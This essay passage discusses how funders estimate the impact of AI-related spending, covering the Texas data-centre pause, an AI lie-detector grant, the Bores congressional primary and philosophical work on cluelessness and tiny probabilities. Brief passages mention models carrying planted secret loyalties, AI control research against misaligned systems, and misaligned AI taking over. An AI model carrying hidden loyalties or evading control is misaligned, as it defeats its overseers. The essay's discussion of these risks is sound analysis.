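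Some developers are doing so. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* describes companies building their own power plants, and Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*, finds that the projects going ahead have their own power, such as an off-grid Chevron plant for Microsoft. But neither article shows that a developer switched to private power because of the pause, or names a data centre that left Texas because of it. A company behind hundreds of others in a queue already had a good reason to build a power plant before August. Developers have a clear incentive to move, but we don't know how much displacement the pause caused.

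Opponents also responded. The law firm Holland & Knight set up a trade association to represent data-centre companies before Texas policymakers, according to its *Texas Gov. Abbott Directs Data Center Audit* (2026). The post on equilibria predicts this kind of reaction to policy advocacy, but its author argues that lobbying at least costs companies money and may not undo all of the advocates' progress.

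In September Abbott added a separate pause on environmental permits for data centres, which ended in mid-November. The grid pause was apparently still in place on 28 November. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own pause after she takes office on 19 January, and Tom's Hardware reports that developers are rushing to get permits before then. Announcing a restriction in advance can therefore speed up some of the activity it is meant to slow.

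The audit may have drawn answers that firms wouldn't otherwise have given. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that when the state's utility commission had earlier asked 377 data-centre firms about their water and power use, only 28 replied. Kern reports that 93 per cent of companies had answered ERCOT's requests by 5 November. The two sets of firms and questions may differ, but the threat of losing a grid connection is a plausible reason for the higher response rate.

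Whether moving off the grid counts as failure depends on the goal. A data centre with its own gas plant puts no load on the public grid, which helps with one of Abbott's aims. It may be worse for people who live beside the plant, and it does nothing to slow AI.

To someone who wants to slow AI, the total computing power available to developers matters more than the number of data centers in Texas. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* quotes an analyst who thinks that if Hinojosa's pause affects only projects without permits, shortages of things like chips will limit construction more than the pause does. If chips are the bottleneck, blocking a site in Texas may mainly change where companies install them.

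A pause that covers ten planned data centres might delay only one of them. In this invented example, developers would never have built four of the ten even without the pause, three switch to private power without losing time, and two move to another state just as quickly. If the tenth opens six months late and its owner rents computing power elsewhere in the meantime, the pause could have almost no effect on AI development.

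### Working through a grant

When the funder considers the researcher who wants to build a lie detector for AI models, she first asks who else might build one. She looks for a specific company team or university group with the skills, the money and a reason to do it, because "the field would get there eventually" is too vague to check. She then asks whether that group has started, and whether the detector would save a company enough money that the company would fund the work itself.

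Next she estimates when the other group would finish and how good its version would be. A detector that would be useful for five years, at 10 units of value a year, is worth 50 units. She might estimate a 60 per cent chance that, without the grant, a company would produce one after a year that was 80 per cent as good. In that case, the grant adds 10 units in the first year and 2 in each of the next four, or 18 in total. If no company would have built one, the grant adds the full 50. The expected gain is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 50, or 30.8 units.

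She then asks how others would respond to the detector. Besides dropping other checks, companies that trust it might release riskier models. If she expects such reactions to cancel a quarter of the gain, about 23 units remain, less than half the total value the researcher could claim for the detector. If she expects them to outweigh the gain, she should decline even though nobody else would build it.

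The researcher isn't the best person to answer these questions alone, because she has an incentive to believe that nobody else would do the work. The funder can ask the rival group what it plans to build, and ask the companies what they would stop doing if they had the detector. A company may answer misleadingly if it would prefer a charity to pay, so its past budgets and published plans are better evidence than a promise. If the funder finds that a company would build the detector next year anyway, she could offer to pay for an independent test of it instead.

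## Putting a number on one local effort, a congressional primary

A slightly better lie detector does slightly more good, but a donation to a campaign almost never changes who wins. In the rare case that it does, its effects include whatever the winner goes on to do in office. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who has written often about political donations, estimated how much a donation to one candidate for Congress would change the risk from AI. He published his calculations so other people could check them, and the election has since taken place.

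### Contributions that usually change nothing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit listed several "mistakes in moral mathematics", including ignoring very small chances. It may be reasonable to disregard a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer who disregarded the same chance of killing a million people would make a serious mistake, because the expected number of deaths is one. Parfit applied the same reasoning to voting, since one vote is very unlikely to decide a national election but affects the whole country if it does.

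Shelly Kagan's 2011 paper *Do I Make a Difference?* applies it to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens he has sold since his last order therefore has an expected effect of one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird as he sold it.

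Two other philosophers, Mark Budolfson and Julia Nefsky, object that this doesn't follow merely because a threshold exists. Budolfson argues that real supply chains have slack, since shops throw some meat away and a single purchase goes unnoticed among much larger fluctuations. If a customer's chance of triggering the order is one in 5,000 instead of one in 25, her expected effect is a two-hundredth of a chicken. Nefsky points out that the average effect of all contributions need not equal the expected effect of one of them, because a person may have good reason to think she is far from the threshold.

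A candidate can win an election by one vote, but a donor often knows something about how close the race will be. If one party's candidate always wins a district by 40 points, an extra vote there has practically no chance of mattering. Neyman therefore had to start with the probability of a very close result.

### What it costs to raise the chance of winning

The candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. He was running for the US House in New York's 12th district, which covers much of Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary in June 2026 was almost certain to win the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning and his main rival, Micah Lasher, 50 to 60 per cent.

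In a first rough model, Neyman assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. He gave Bores a two in three chance of finishing in the top two, and a one in two chance of losing if he did. Multiplying the three gives a 1 in 90 chance, or about 1.1 per cent, that Bores would lose by less than one point. A more careful model, which drew vote shares at random around his best guess for each candidate, gave 1.45 per cent. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point. Neyman settled on a 1.6 per cent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

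He then guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every $300 of extra advertising. An extra 1,000 votes would cost $300,000 and turn defeat into victory 1.6 per cent of the time, or $187,500 for each percentage point added to the chance of winning. Each extra vote would have about a 1 in 62,500 chance of deciding the race.

Neyman made two adjustments. Early money is worth more because politicians and unions prefer to endorse a candidate who looks likely to win. Political operatives generally told him that it was worth two to four times as much as late money, and he stayed near the low end because they have an incentive to make donors hurry. He used a multiplier of 2.5 for donations on the day Bores announced his campaign, and 2 for the rest of 2025. He also expected that if Bores raised more, opponents would spend more against him, which would make donations about 10 per cent less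 effective. For a donation on the first day, the calculation is:

$187,500 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000

Neyman rounded this to $85,000 and thought there was an even chance that the true figure lay between about $40,000 and $170,000.

A large funder couldn't have bought a percentage point for $85,000 alone, because each donor could give the campaign at most $7,000, half of it reserved for the general election. Giving $85,000 would have taken at least 13 people. To spend more, a funder would have needed a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with a candidate. Neyman thought super PAC spending might be only a quarter as effective as early donations. At that rate, a percentage point would have cost about $340,000.

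### What the seat could be worth

Neyman estimated the benefit of a win by multiplying four numbers:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

He thought the probability of existential catastrophe would be about 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions on AI than if it made generally unwise ones. He attributed a tenth of that difference to Congress. He supposed that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on AI, then doubled the result because Bores might do as much good outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary. This gives a reduction of two basis points, or 0.02 percentage points, in the probability of existential catastrophe.

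All four numbers rest on judgement alone. Neyman said they reflected his own views and gave the steps so that readers could substitute their own. Among the cost estimates, past elections support the turnout figure, but the price of a vote, the early-money multiplier and the allowance for opponents are also largely guesses.

The 2 per cent is high for one politician. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share of its influence would be about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of that figure. Neyman's reason was that Bores might be the only member who both understood AI safety and put it first. Such a member could get money for safety research into a $7 trillion budget, improve other people's AI bills, or sponsor a major bill once the politics allowed it. Budolfson's point about slack applies more to influence in Congress than to the election, because party leaders control which bills reach a vote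 and can often ignore one member's pressure.

Doubling the result also assumes a lot. Neyman gave Bores, if he won, a 4 per cent chance of a cabinet-level job, 2 per cent of becoming a governor and 0.2 per cent of becoming president. If the whole second basis point came from those jobs, each would have to be worth about 16 basis points on average. That is conceivable for someone running a president's AI policy, but much less so for a governor. Neyman also expected a victory to encourage other politicians to take up AI safety, which could account for some of the second basis point.

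Winning is worth two basis points, so a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth 0.02 basis points. That increase costs $85,000, which works out to $4.25 million per basis point ($85,000 / 0.02).

### Dickens's check

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) used Squiggle, a tool for calculating with ranges, to rebuild the cost side of the estimate. He found the structure reasonable but criticized Neyman mainly for using a single best guess for each input, so he replaced most of these guesses with ranges that reflected his own uncertainty.

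The price of a vote mattered most to the estimate. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research and found one study, of congressional elections from 1990 to 2000, that implied $145 per vote. That figure may not apply to primaries, which have more undecided voters than general elections. In an experiment, campaign mailings changed one vote for every 12 households, which would make votes implausibly cheap. He kept Neyman's $300 as reasonable but gave it a range with an upper quartile ten times the lower one. He called the early-money multiplier and the 10 per cent allowance for opponents "completely made up", and thought the allowance was probably too low.

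Dickens's middle 50 per cent range for the cost of one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000. He compared this with a range of $49,000 to $210,000, which he inferred from Neyman's post for donations made later in 2025. The two ranges overlap heavily, as expected, because Dickens started from Neyman's model and used mostly Neyman's central guesses. His check makes an arithmetical mistake unlikely, but it provides little independent evidence that a vote costs $300. He thought another five to ten hours of research could improve the $300 estimate, which would have been little work given that donors went on to spend millions.

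He also pointed out that the model he had checked stops at winning the election. Donors ultimately want to know what it costs to prevent a catastrophe, which would require modeling how one representative changes legislation and how that legislation changes the risk. Neyman covers this part in a few lines by multiplying four numbers. If we keep Neyman's estimate of two basis points, Dickens's range becomes $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. If the seat could be worth ten times more or ten times less than Neyman thought, the range widens to between $180,000 and $190 million per basis point.

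### How the race developed

In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made Bores its main target. By April 2026 it had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements against him. Neyman revised his figures that month in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, raising his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent, partly because he thought the attacks had brought Bores favourable news coverage.

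Donations had nevertheless become less useful. Neyman now thought $3,500 would gain about five votes, or $700 a vote, because so much other money was already in the race. It was also too late for donations to signal early strength. A close result looked more likely, which partly made up for this. He estimated that $3,500 would raise the chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, so a full point would cost just under $350,000, four times the October price. He also thought a win would be worth more than he had first supposed. Members of Congress were being warned that Leading the Future would attack them if they supported AI safety, and a Bores victory would make that threat less credible.

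Bores lost on 23 June. With most votes counted, Lasher had about 39 per cent and Bores 35, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, while super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. More than $13 million of the money for Bores came from a group in a network that the AI company Anthropic funds indirectly. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put at least $10 million behind Lasher.

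The attacks may have helped Bores more than they hurt him. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, claims in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but the betting odds are consistent with his account. Transformer reports that the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance in November and 31 per cent the day before the vote. Neyman had already found markets at about 30 per cent in April, before much of the money supporting Bores arrived. His odds therefore barely changed as the late money came in, though without it Bloomberg's spending might have pushed them down.

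The result gives a rough check on the price of a vote. If 90,000 people voted, as in earlier primaries, Bores received about 31,500 votes. At $19 million, that is about $600 per vote, even on the absurd assumption that nobody would have voted for him without the spending. If he would have received 25 per cent anyway, as Neyman guessed in October, the money gained him about 9,000 votes at more than $2,000 each. These are averages over a very expensive campaign, and they ignore the votes that opponents' advertisements took away. The first $85,000 could still have been a bargain, but anyone who used $300 a vote to justify the last million dollars was probably far too optimistic.

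### A rival who had sponsored the same bill

Neyman's calculation has no separate term for what Lasher would do in Congress. Lasher co-sponsored the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and its text lists him directly after Bores among the members who introduced it.

The list has 41 names, however, so co-sponsoring shows that Lasher supported the bill but not that he would spend much effort on AI in Washington. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher pledged after his victory to pursue the same regulatory agenda as Bores. But according to Transformer, Lasher made AI less central to his campaign, and his commitments included a national pause on building data centres, limits on government surveillance with AI and a wage insurance program. Bores had called for independent safety tests of the most advanced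 models and a possible kill switch, which bear more directly on catastrophe.

Suppose Lasher does half as much good as Bores would have done. Replacing him with Bores then gains one basis point instead of two, and the October price doubles to $8.5 million. In general, if the rival would do a fraction s of the good, the price is:

$4.25 million ÷ (1 − s)

If the rival would do nine tenths as much good, the figure is $42.5 million. If the rival would do just as much good, no donation is worth making for this purpose, however cheap the votes are. The relevant rival is whoever would narrowly beat Bores. In this race that was most likely Lasher, but it could have been Jack Schlossberg, who finished third.

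Neyman might answer that the 2 per cent improvement was already measured against Bores's likely replacement. If so, halving it would discount for Lasher twice. His post doesn't make this clear, so a funder using the estimate would need to ask him. She could also have looked up the bill's sponsors in a few minutes in October 2025, before donating.

Lasher won the general election on 3 November (Campbell, 2026, *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*). His votes and bills over the next two years will show how good a substitute he is for Bores, although nobody can observe what Bores would have done.

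### What one defeat can show

In October, Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning, and Bores lost. A loss was 80 per cent likely on that forecast and would have been 99 per cent likely on a forecast that gave him a 1 per cent chance. The result therefore favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2 to 1, which is too little to distinguish between the two.

A long series of races could show whether the forecasts are reliable. If ten candidates each have a 20 per cent chance, all ten will lose about 11 per cent of the time, so ten defeats would be weak evidence against the forecasts. Thirty defeats in a row would happen about once in 800 series, and donors should then stop trusting the forecasts. Few candidates for Congress make AI safety their main issue, so a series that long would take many years to collect unless the forecaster also made predictions about ordinary races.

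The four-point margin is a little more informative than the defeat itself. On a turnout of 90,000, it comes to about 3,600 votes, so an extra $85,000 would not have changed the outcome at any of the prices Neyman considered. But a margin that size was ordinary under his model, in which the winner could lead by up to 30 points. A donor who gave $3,500 in October made no difference to who won, as she should have expected. Whether she made a good decision depends on what she could have known then, including who sponsored the RAISE Act.

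A 3,600-vote win for Bores would not have shown that the estimate of two basis points was right either, because winning a primary provides no evidence about how much a representative changes the risk of catastrophe.

### Comparing prices per basis point

The table shows how the price changes as a funder alters the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cost of one percentage point of winning | Value of the seat in basis points | Price per basis point |
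|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, first day of campaign | $85,000 | 2 | $4.25 million |
| Dickens's middle 50 per cent range | $36,000–$380,000 | 2 | $1.8–19 million |
| Neyman's cost in April 2026 | about $350,000 | 2 | about $17.5 million |
| The same cost, with a rival who does half as much good | about $350,000 | 1 | about $35 million |
| The same cost and rival, with every benefit a tenth as large | about $350,000 | 0.1 | about $350 million |

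One reader who praised Neyman's estimate in 2025 compared it with two other figures: $100 million per basis point as the bar for a good bet, and roughly $3.5 billion per basis point as what funders should be willing to pay. Both are judgments about what to pay for a basis point, so they don't show that anyone has bought one at that price. Greaves and MacAskill assumed in 2021 that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk by at least a tenth of a basis point, which implies a price of at most $10 billion per basis point. Their estimate for NASA's asteroid survey implies at most $20 trillion.

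Neyman's October price is more than 20 times better than the $100 million bar and more than 2,000 times better than Greaves and MacAskill's figure. Part of the gap need not reflect an error. Their figure is a deliberately cautious lower bound and covers a billion dollars, while Neyman was pricing the first donations to one promising campaign, which could absorb very little money at that rate. But we would also expect a gap this large if someone had looked at many opportunities and picked the one they had overestimated most. The estimate in the last row of the table would fail the $100 million bar, and a funder could reach that estimate using reasonable assumptions.

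She would learn more by comparing the donation with other ways of reducing the same risk than with malaria nets, because an error in the overall level of danger would affect both sides. Nets save a life for about $4,000. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a basis point of risk reduction is worth ten billion lives, so the donation beats nets at any price below $40 trillion per basis point. If she counts only people alive today, and assumes that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion of them, a basis point is worth 800,000 lives. That comes to about $5 a life at Neyman's October price and about $440 in the last row of the table. Somebody who rejects longtermism could therefore still find the donation attractive, provided she accepts the estimates of the risk and of what Bores could do about it.

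### Other errors to look for

Replacing ranges with single numbers can distort an estimate in either direction. Suppose raising a candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point is equally likely to cost $40,000 or $400,000. The average cost is $220,000 a point. But $400,000 would buy either ten points or one, an average of 5.5, which is about $73,000 a point. A funder who wants expected value should average what her money achieves, so using $220,000 would make the campaign look three times as expensive as it is. Using the most likely value of each input can make a campaign look better than it is, if the estimator ignores a small chance that the inputs are very bad.

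Supporters can count the same benefit twice. Neyman guessed that Bores's election would add about $50 million a year to public funding for technical research on catastrophic AI risk. That money is one of the ways Bores could make Congress 2 per cent better, so a funder who added it to the two basis points would count it twice. The early-money multiplier can also lead to double counting, because endorsements bring in votes and donations that another part of a model may already include.

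Double counting also happens between donors. Suppose two groups each gain 600 votes for a candidate who wins by 500. Each group can truthfully say that he would have lost without it. A researcher who adds up their claims will count two seats won instead of one. The mistake is easy to make in a race like this one, where several super PACs supported the same candidate.

Political donations are public, and Neyman warned that they could keep a donor out of a government job. For a researcher in AI governance, he put the chance of an administration that discriminates against such donors at 50 per cent, and the chance that it would reject her because of the donation at 40 per cent. If she has an even chance of wanting such a job, and would do 2 per cent as much good in it as Bores would by being elected, her expected loss is 0.2 per cent of the value of his election. A donation of $7,000 at the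 October price gains only about 0.08 per cent of that value, so she would do more good by keeping her money.

In his October estimate, Neyman made only a small allowance for the message a defeat would send. He raised his discount for opponents from 8.5 to 10 per cent, partly because he expected some people to take a loss as a reason to fear super PAC spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Bores's supporters wanted to be able to say they had elected a champion of AI regulation. They spent more than $19 million, and he lost. If donations make a race more prominent and the candidate will probably lose it, the most likely result is a more prominent defeat. The damage from this defeat may be small, since Leading the Future didn't claim credit for it and Axios concluded that candidates had little reason to drop the issue. A funder considering another race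 that the candidate will probably lose should still put a value on defeat as well as victory, and weight each by its probability.

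## Deciding when the direction of the effect is unknown or its probability tiny

Neyman assumed that electing Bores would make a catastrophe less likely, and a funder who relies on his price per basis point has to make the same assumption. If Bores's election would have provoked a backlash that blocked better bills, the low cost per vote would have let donors do more harm. Even when an estimate gets the direction right, it can depend on a probability so small that acting on the estimate looks foolish.

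### Karnofsky's odds

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. In a July 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (*#226*, released on 30 October), he discussed how often AI safety work backfires.

The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that some alignment and security projects are about 60 per cent likely to help and 40 per cent likely to hurt over the next 20 to 50 years, if they have any effect at all. Over a billion years, he thought 51/49 was more realistic. Karnofsky agreed that 60/40 odds are more reasonable the smaller the scope of the intended impact. For people who hope to improve humanity's whole future, he expects odds worse than 51/49 and only slightly better than even.

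He gave several reasons. Alignment research could draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or convince a company that it has solved the problem. Methods for making AI obedient could help a small group seize power. A researcher might do harm by annoying the wrong person at the wrong time.

Doubts can arise even about a project that looks safe, such as protecting AI models from sabotage. Karnofsky favours this work because partial success is useful. If attackers have planted secret loyalties in the models of seven companies out of ten, people can still rely on the other three. But Wiblin mentioned a Center for AI Safety paper suggesting that fear of sabotage could discourage the United States and China from racing, since neither could trust its own models. Better protection would weaken that deterrent. Karnofsky replied that both countries might race anyway.

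### What the odds imply

Suppose a broad effort and a narrow one can each turn out well or badly, and that each one's possible gain and loss are the same size. Call that size M for the broad effort and m for the narrow one. Their expected values are:

broad effort at 51/49: 0.51M − 0.49M = 0.02M

narrow effort at 60/40: 0.6m − 0.4m = 0.2m

The broad effort is better only if M is more than ten times m. At odds of 50.1/49.9, which are closer to what Karnofsky expects, M would have to be more than a hundred times m.

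If we count future people, AI safety spending can do more expected good than bednets even when it is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted figures, it does at least 4,000 times as much good as bednets. If it could instead do either 4,000 times as much good or an equal amount of harm, and bednets certainly help, it does more expected good whenever its chance of helping is above 50.0125 per cent. But it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish a 50.0125 per cent chance from a 49.99 per cent one.

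The calculation also assumes that the possible gain and loss are equal. At 51/49, a broad effort becomes harmful in expectation if the loss is just over 4 per cent larger than the gain. At 60/40, the loss would have to be more than 50 per cent larger. The result depends on the chance of having no effect too, and Wiblin thinks almost all AI safety work will make no difference. If the broad effort affects anything only one time in a thousand and the narrow one always does, M has to be more than 10,000 times m.

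The liability study may be 60 per cent likely to help injured workers, but those odds don't carry over to its effect on the next thousand years, which could be as hard to predict as that of any AI project. Karnofsky says the same of bednets. He thinks the odds that their effect on all future generations is good are very close to 50/50. A funder who chooses the study for its better odds is therefore choosing it for its near-term benefits.

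Wiblin objected that doubling all the work on AI safety would surely be more than 51 per cent likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because errors in different directions tend to cancel. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51 per cent chance of doing one unit of good and otherwise do one unit of harm, they have about a 98 per cent chance of doing more good than harm overall. But if the projects all rely on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop, their errors won't cancel, and doubling the work will add to them.

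Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on. But because the direction of the effect is so uncertain, he doubts that working on it is many orders of magnitude better than working on other causes.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

*The Cluelessness Objection*, a discussion of utilitarianism, reconstructs an influential argument by the philosopher James Lenman. The argument starts from the premise that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be. If so, a theory on which we should choose the action with the best consequences seems to give no guidance.

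Greaves answers part of this worry by distinguishing simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as her example of helping somebody across the road, she thinks we can treat the unforeseeable effects as cancelling out. In a complex case, we have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a state AI law might build support for a strong federal law, or it might give opponents a weak text to promote instead.

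Not knowing which of two options is better is different from knowing they are equally good. If they are exactly tied, adding $10 to one makes it better. But a $10 discount on the campaign won't help a funder decide if she can't tell whether the state law would make the world safer.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen gives a complex case in which a donor chooses between malaria nets and a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. Nets save lives, but they could also increase population growth, which might speed up technological progress or deplete resources. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) adds invented numbers to his example.

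| | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people if resources run out | Future people if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donate to nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Donate to wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 per cent. If she pays for nets, her evidence is compatible with any chance from 30 to 80 per cent. The wish is worth 1 − 30 + 35, or 6 units, while the nets are worth anything from 15 to −60. The nets are better only if the chance that resources run out when she pays for them is below 36 per cent.

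Mogensen argues that when evidence is this thin, a range of probabilities describes our beliefs better than a single number. On this approach, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range and better at some. Neither charity is better than the other by this standard, so a donor who cares only about total consequences may choose either, even though one saves a life and the other grants a wish.

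A range of probabilities doesn't always leave us clueless. If the chance of depletion with nets were somewhere between 5 and 35 per cent, nets would be better at every probability in that range. So people who disagree about AI safety need to ask whether the reasonable range includes serious harm. Greaves and MacAskill think no reasonable range goes as low as a thousandth of a life saved per $100 of AI safety spending. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They cite Friederich's examples of well-meant efforts that could backfire, such as nuclear disarmament that weakens deterrence or pandemic research that helps someone build a biological weapon.

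### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, goes further in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), arguing that we haven't conceived of many of the outcomes that matter and can describe others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that destroys everything of value and one that leaves humans 1 per cent of the reachable universe. We also can't assume that the possibilities we know about are representative. People who like to act may think of more reasons to act, and researchers hear mostly about ideas that interest their colleagues.

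He applies this to research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. The research might prevent a takeover, or it might make companies complacent. He allows that it could lower the probability that AI systems disempower humans and then settle space by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise it by as much as 1. He admits he made up the numbers, and says this supports his argument because nobody has grounds for a more precise range. Even if the research did prevent a takeover, he thinks we couldn't be sure that the humans who settled space would do better than the AI.

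In a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, presents the argument as three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, which count everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
- If our picture of the consequences is too vague, we have no such reason, and we can't compare the actions.
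- Our picture is that vague for every pair of actions.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

One reply is that possibilities we haven't thought of are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that they stop cancelling when we discover one. For example, a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds may realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. That discovery might make her more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of, but it's unclear by how much. This shows that exact symmetry would be a coincidence, but not that the imbalance is large enough to outweigh a strong reason on one side.

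Others say our judgements only need to be slightly better than chance. Forecasters have good records on events a few months or years away, but nobody has a record of predicting which of two policies will make the next thousand years go better. DiGiovanni also thinks our intuitions could track something other than the truth, such as biases in which possibilities occur to us.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people face the same difficulties in everyday decisions, where we don't consider them clueless. For example, a business owner can't list every outcome of hiring someone. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison between options fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, which happens much more often for the far future. His answer allows for differences of degree. Predicting whether companies will drop other safety checks after adopting a lie detector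 is more like predicting how a hire will turn out than predicting the fate of the universe, and a funder can investigate it.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the first premise is about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, which we may be able to infer from indirect evidence. A patient who can't read an X-ray can still have good reason to expect a doctor to prefer surgery. The reply is promising if such evidence exists, but nobody has experience with anything like the arrival of superintelligence, as doctors have with surgery.

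The philosopher Richard Chappell rejects the conclusion because he thinks some actions obviously have better consequences than others. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can directly perceive an action's total consequences. But if Chappell is more certain that preventing a nuclear war is good than of any of the three premises, he can reasonably infer that one of them is false without knowing which.

DiGiovanni doesn't claim that nothing we do matters. Rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us. The argument applies to both the liability study and research on advanced AI, so it provides no long-run reason to prefer the study.

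### Setting aside the unknown effects

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing as a way to act despite cluelessness. We set aside the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. In the charity example, the donor sets aside the effects on future people. The nets are worth 10 units to one child and the wish is worth 1 to the other, so she should buy nets.

We are usually more clueless about distant effects than about near ones, so Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term benefits over longtermism. The funder would set aside the liability study's possible influence on later AI law and count the injured workers it might help. She still shouldn't assume that the study is better than research on advanced AI. An AI catastrophe could kill people alive today, and if she thinks the research is 60 per cent likely to make the next 30 years safer, she has no reason to set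 that effect aside.

A funder who sets aside, one at a time, the people for whom she can't tell which project is better may choose the project that does less good in total. Suppose project A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit, and gives 10 units to Ben if a certain event happens or to Cal if it doesn't. Project B gives 20 units to Cal if the event happens or to Ben if it doesn't. Nobody can estimate the event's probability, so it is unclear which project is better for Ben or for Cal. If the funder sets both of them aside, she will choose project A for Ann's sake, even though A always produces 11 units in total and B always produces 20.

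Kollin and colleagues therefore favour "top-down" bracketing, which relies on the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the funder chooses B. If several such groups favour different options, the method may give no answer.

Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may set different people aside. Someone who followed these rankings one trade at a time could end up with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that she should consider whole plans, and first rule out any that would require a choice she can already tell is worse overall. They aren't confident that this is the best solution, partly because it may not always recommend gathering useful information.

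The result also depends on how we group the effects. Suppose a safety law benefits workers in its own state by 10 units and harms consumers there by 4. It may also move dangerous work to or from another state, which would affect workers there by anywhere from −30 to 20. If the funder groups effects by state, she sets the other state aside, counts a gain of 6, and supports the law. If she groups them by type, she sets aside the effect on worker safety, which ranges from −20 to 30, and opposes the law because only the loss of 4 to consumers remains.

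Kollin and colleagues suggest grouping by person, by short episodes of a person's life, or by regions of space and time. They think regions may work better for the far future because our actions affect who will be born. That is a matter of convenience, and a funder should be cautious if drawing the boundaries differently would change her decision.

A critic can also object that an effect still matters even if we can't predict it. Kollin and colleagues allow that bracketing may tell us what to choose without telling us which option is better. That won't satisfy someone who believes we should always choose the better option.

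### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Ignoring very small probabilities wouldn't solve the donor's problem in the charity example, because the chance of depletion is at least 30 per cent. Tiny probabilities are a problem even for a funder who knows the direction and size of an effect.

A donor could spend $1 million on bednets and save about 250 lives. Suppose the same money could instead buy a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of saving 10²⁴ lives. The expected value is a million lives, 4,000 times as many, but she would almost certainly save nobody. Tarsney acknowledged that his model's case for reducing existential risk could depend on probabilities this small.

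The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that avoiding this result creates other problems. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. She can exchange it for a ticket that offers ten years but has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. She can then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 exchanges her ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so she will almost certainly die that night.

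Beckstead and Thomas call her choice reckless if she accepts every exchange. They call it timid if she refuses one, since she then gives up a vastly longer life to avoid a slight fall in probability. She could also say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. Then she can no longer choose among many options by comparing them two at a time. The paradox means that a funder can't reject a long shot merely because expected value has a strange implication, though it doesn't show that recklessness is right.

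Bradley Monton, another philosopher, argues that people should treat small enough probabilities as zero. He thinks the threshold can vary from person to person, within reason. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000. By that standard, a voter in the New York primary should have ignored Neyman's one in 62,500 chance that an extra vote would decide the race.

Petra Kosonen, who has studied ways of discounting small probabilities, points out that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we describe it. A project with a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this century is above Buffon's threshold, but if we treat prevention on each day as a separate outcome, each one falls far below the threshold. A better method ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. This avoids the problem with dates, because the outcomes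 in which the project succeeds still have a combined probability of one in 1,000.

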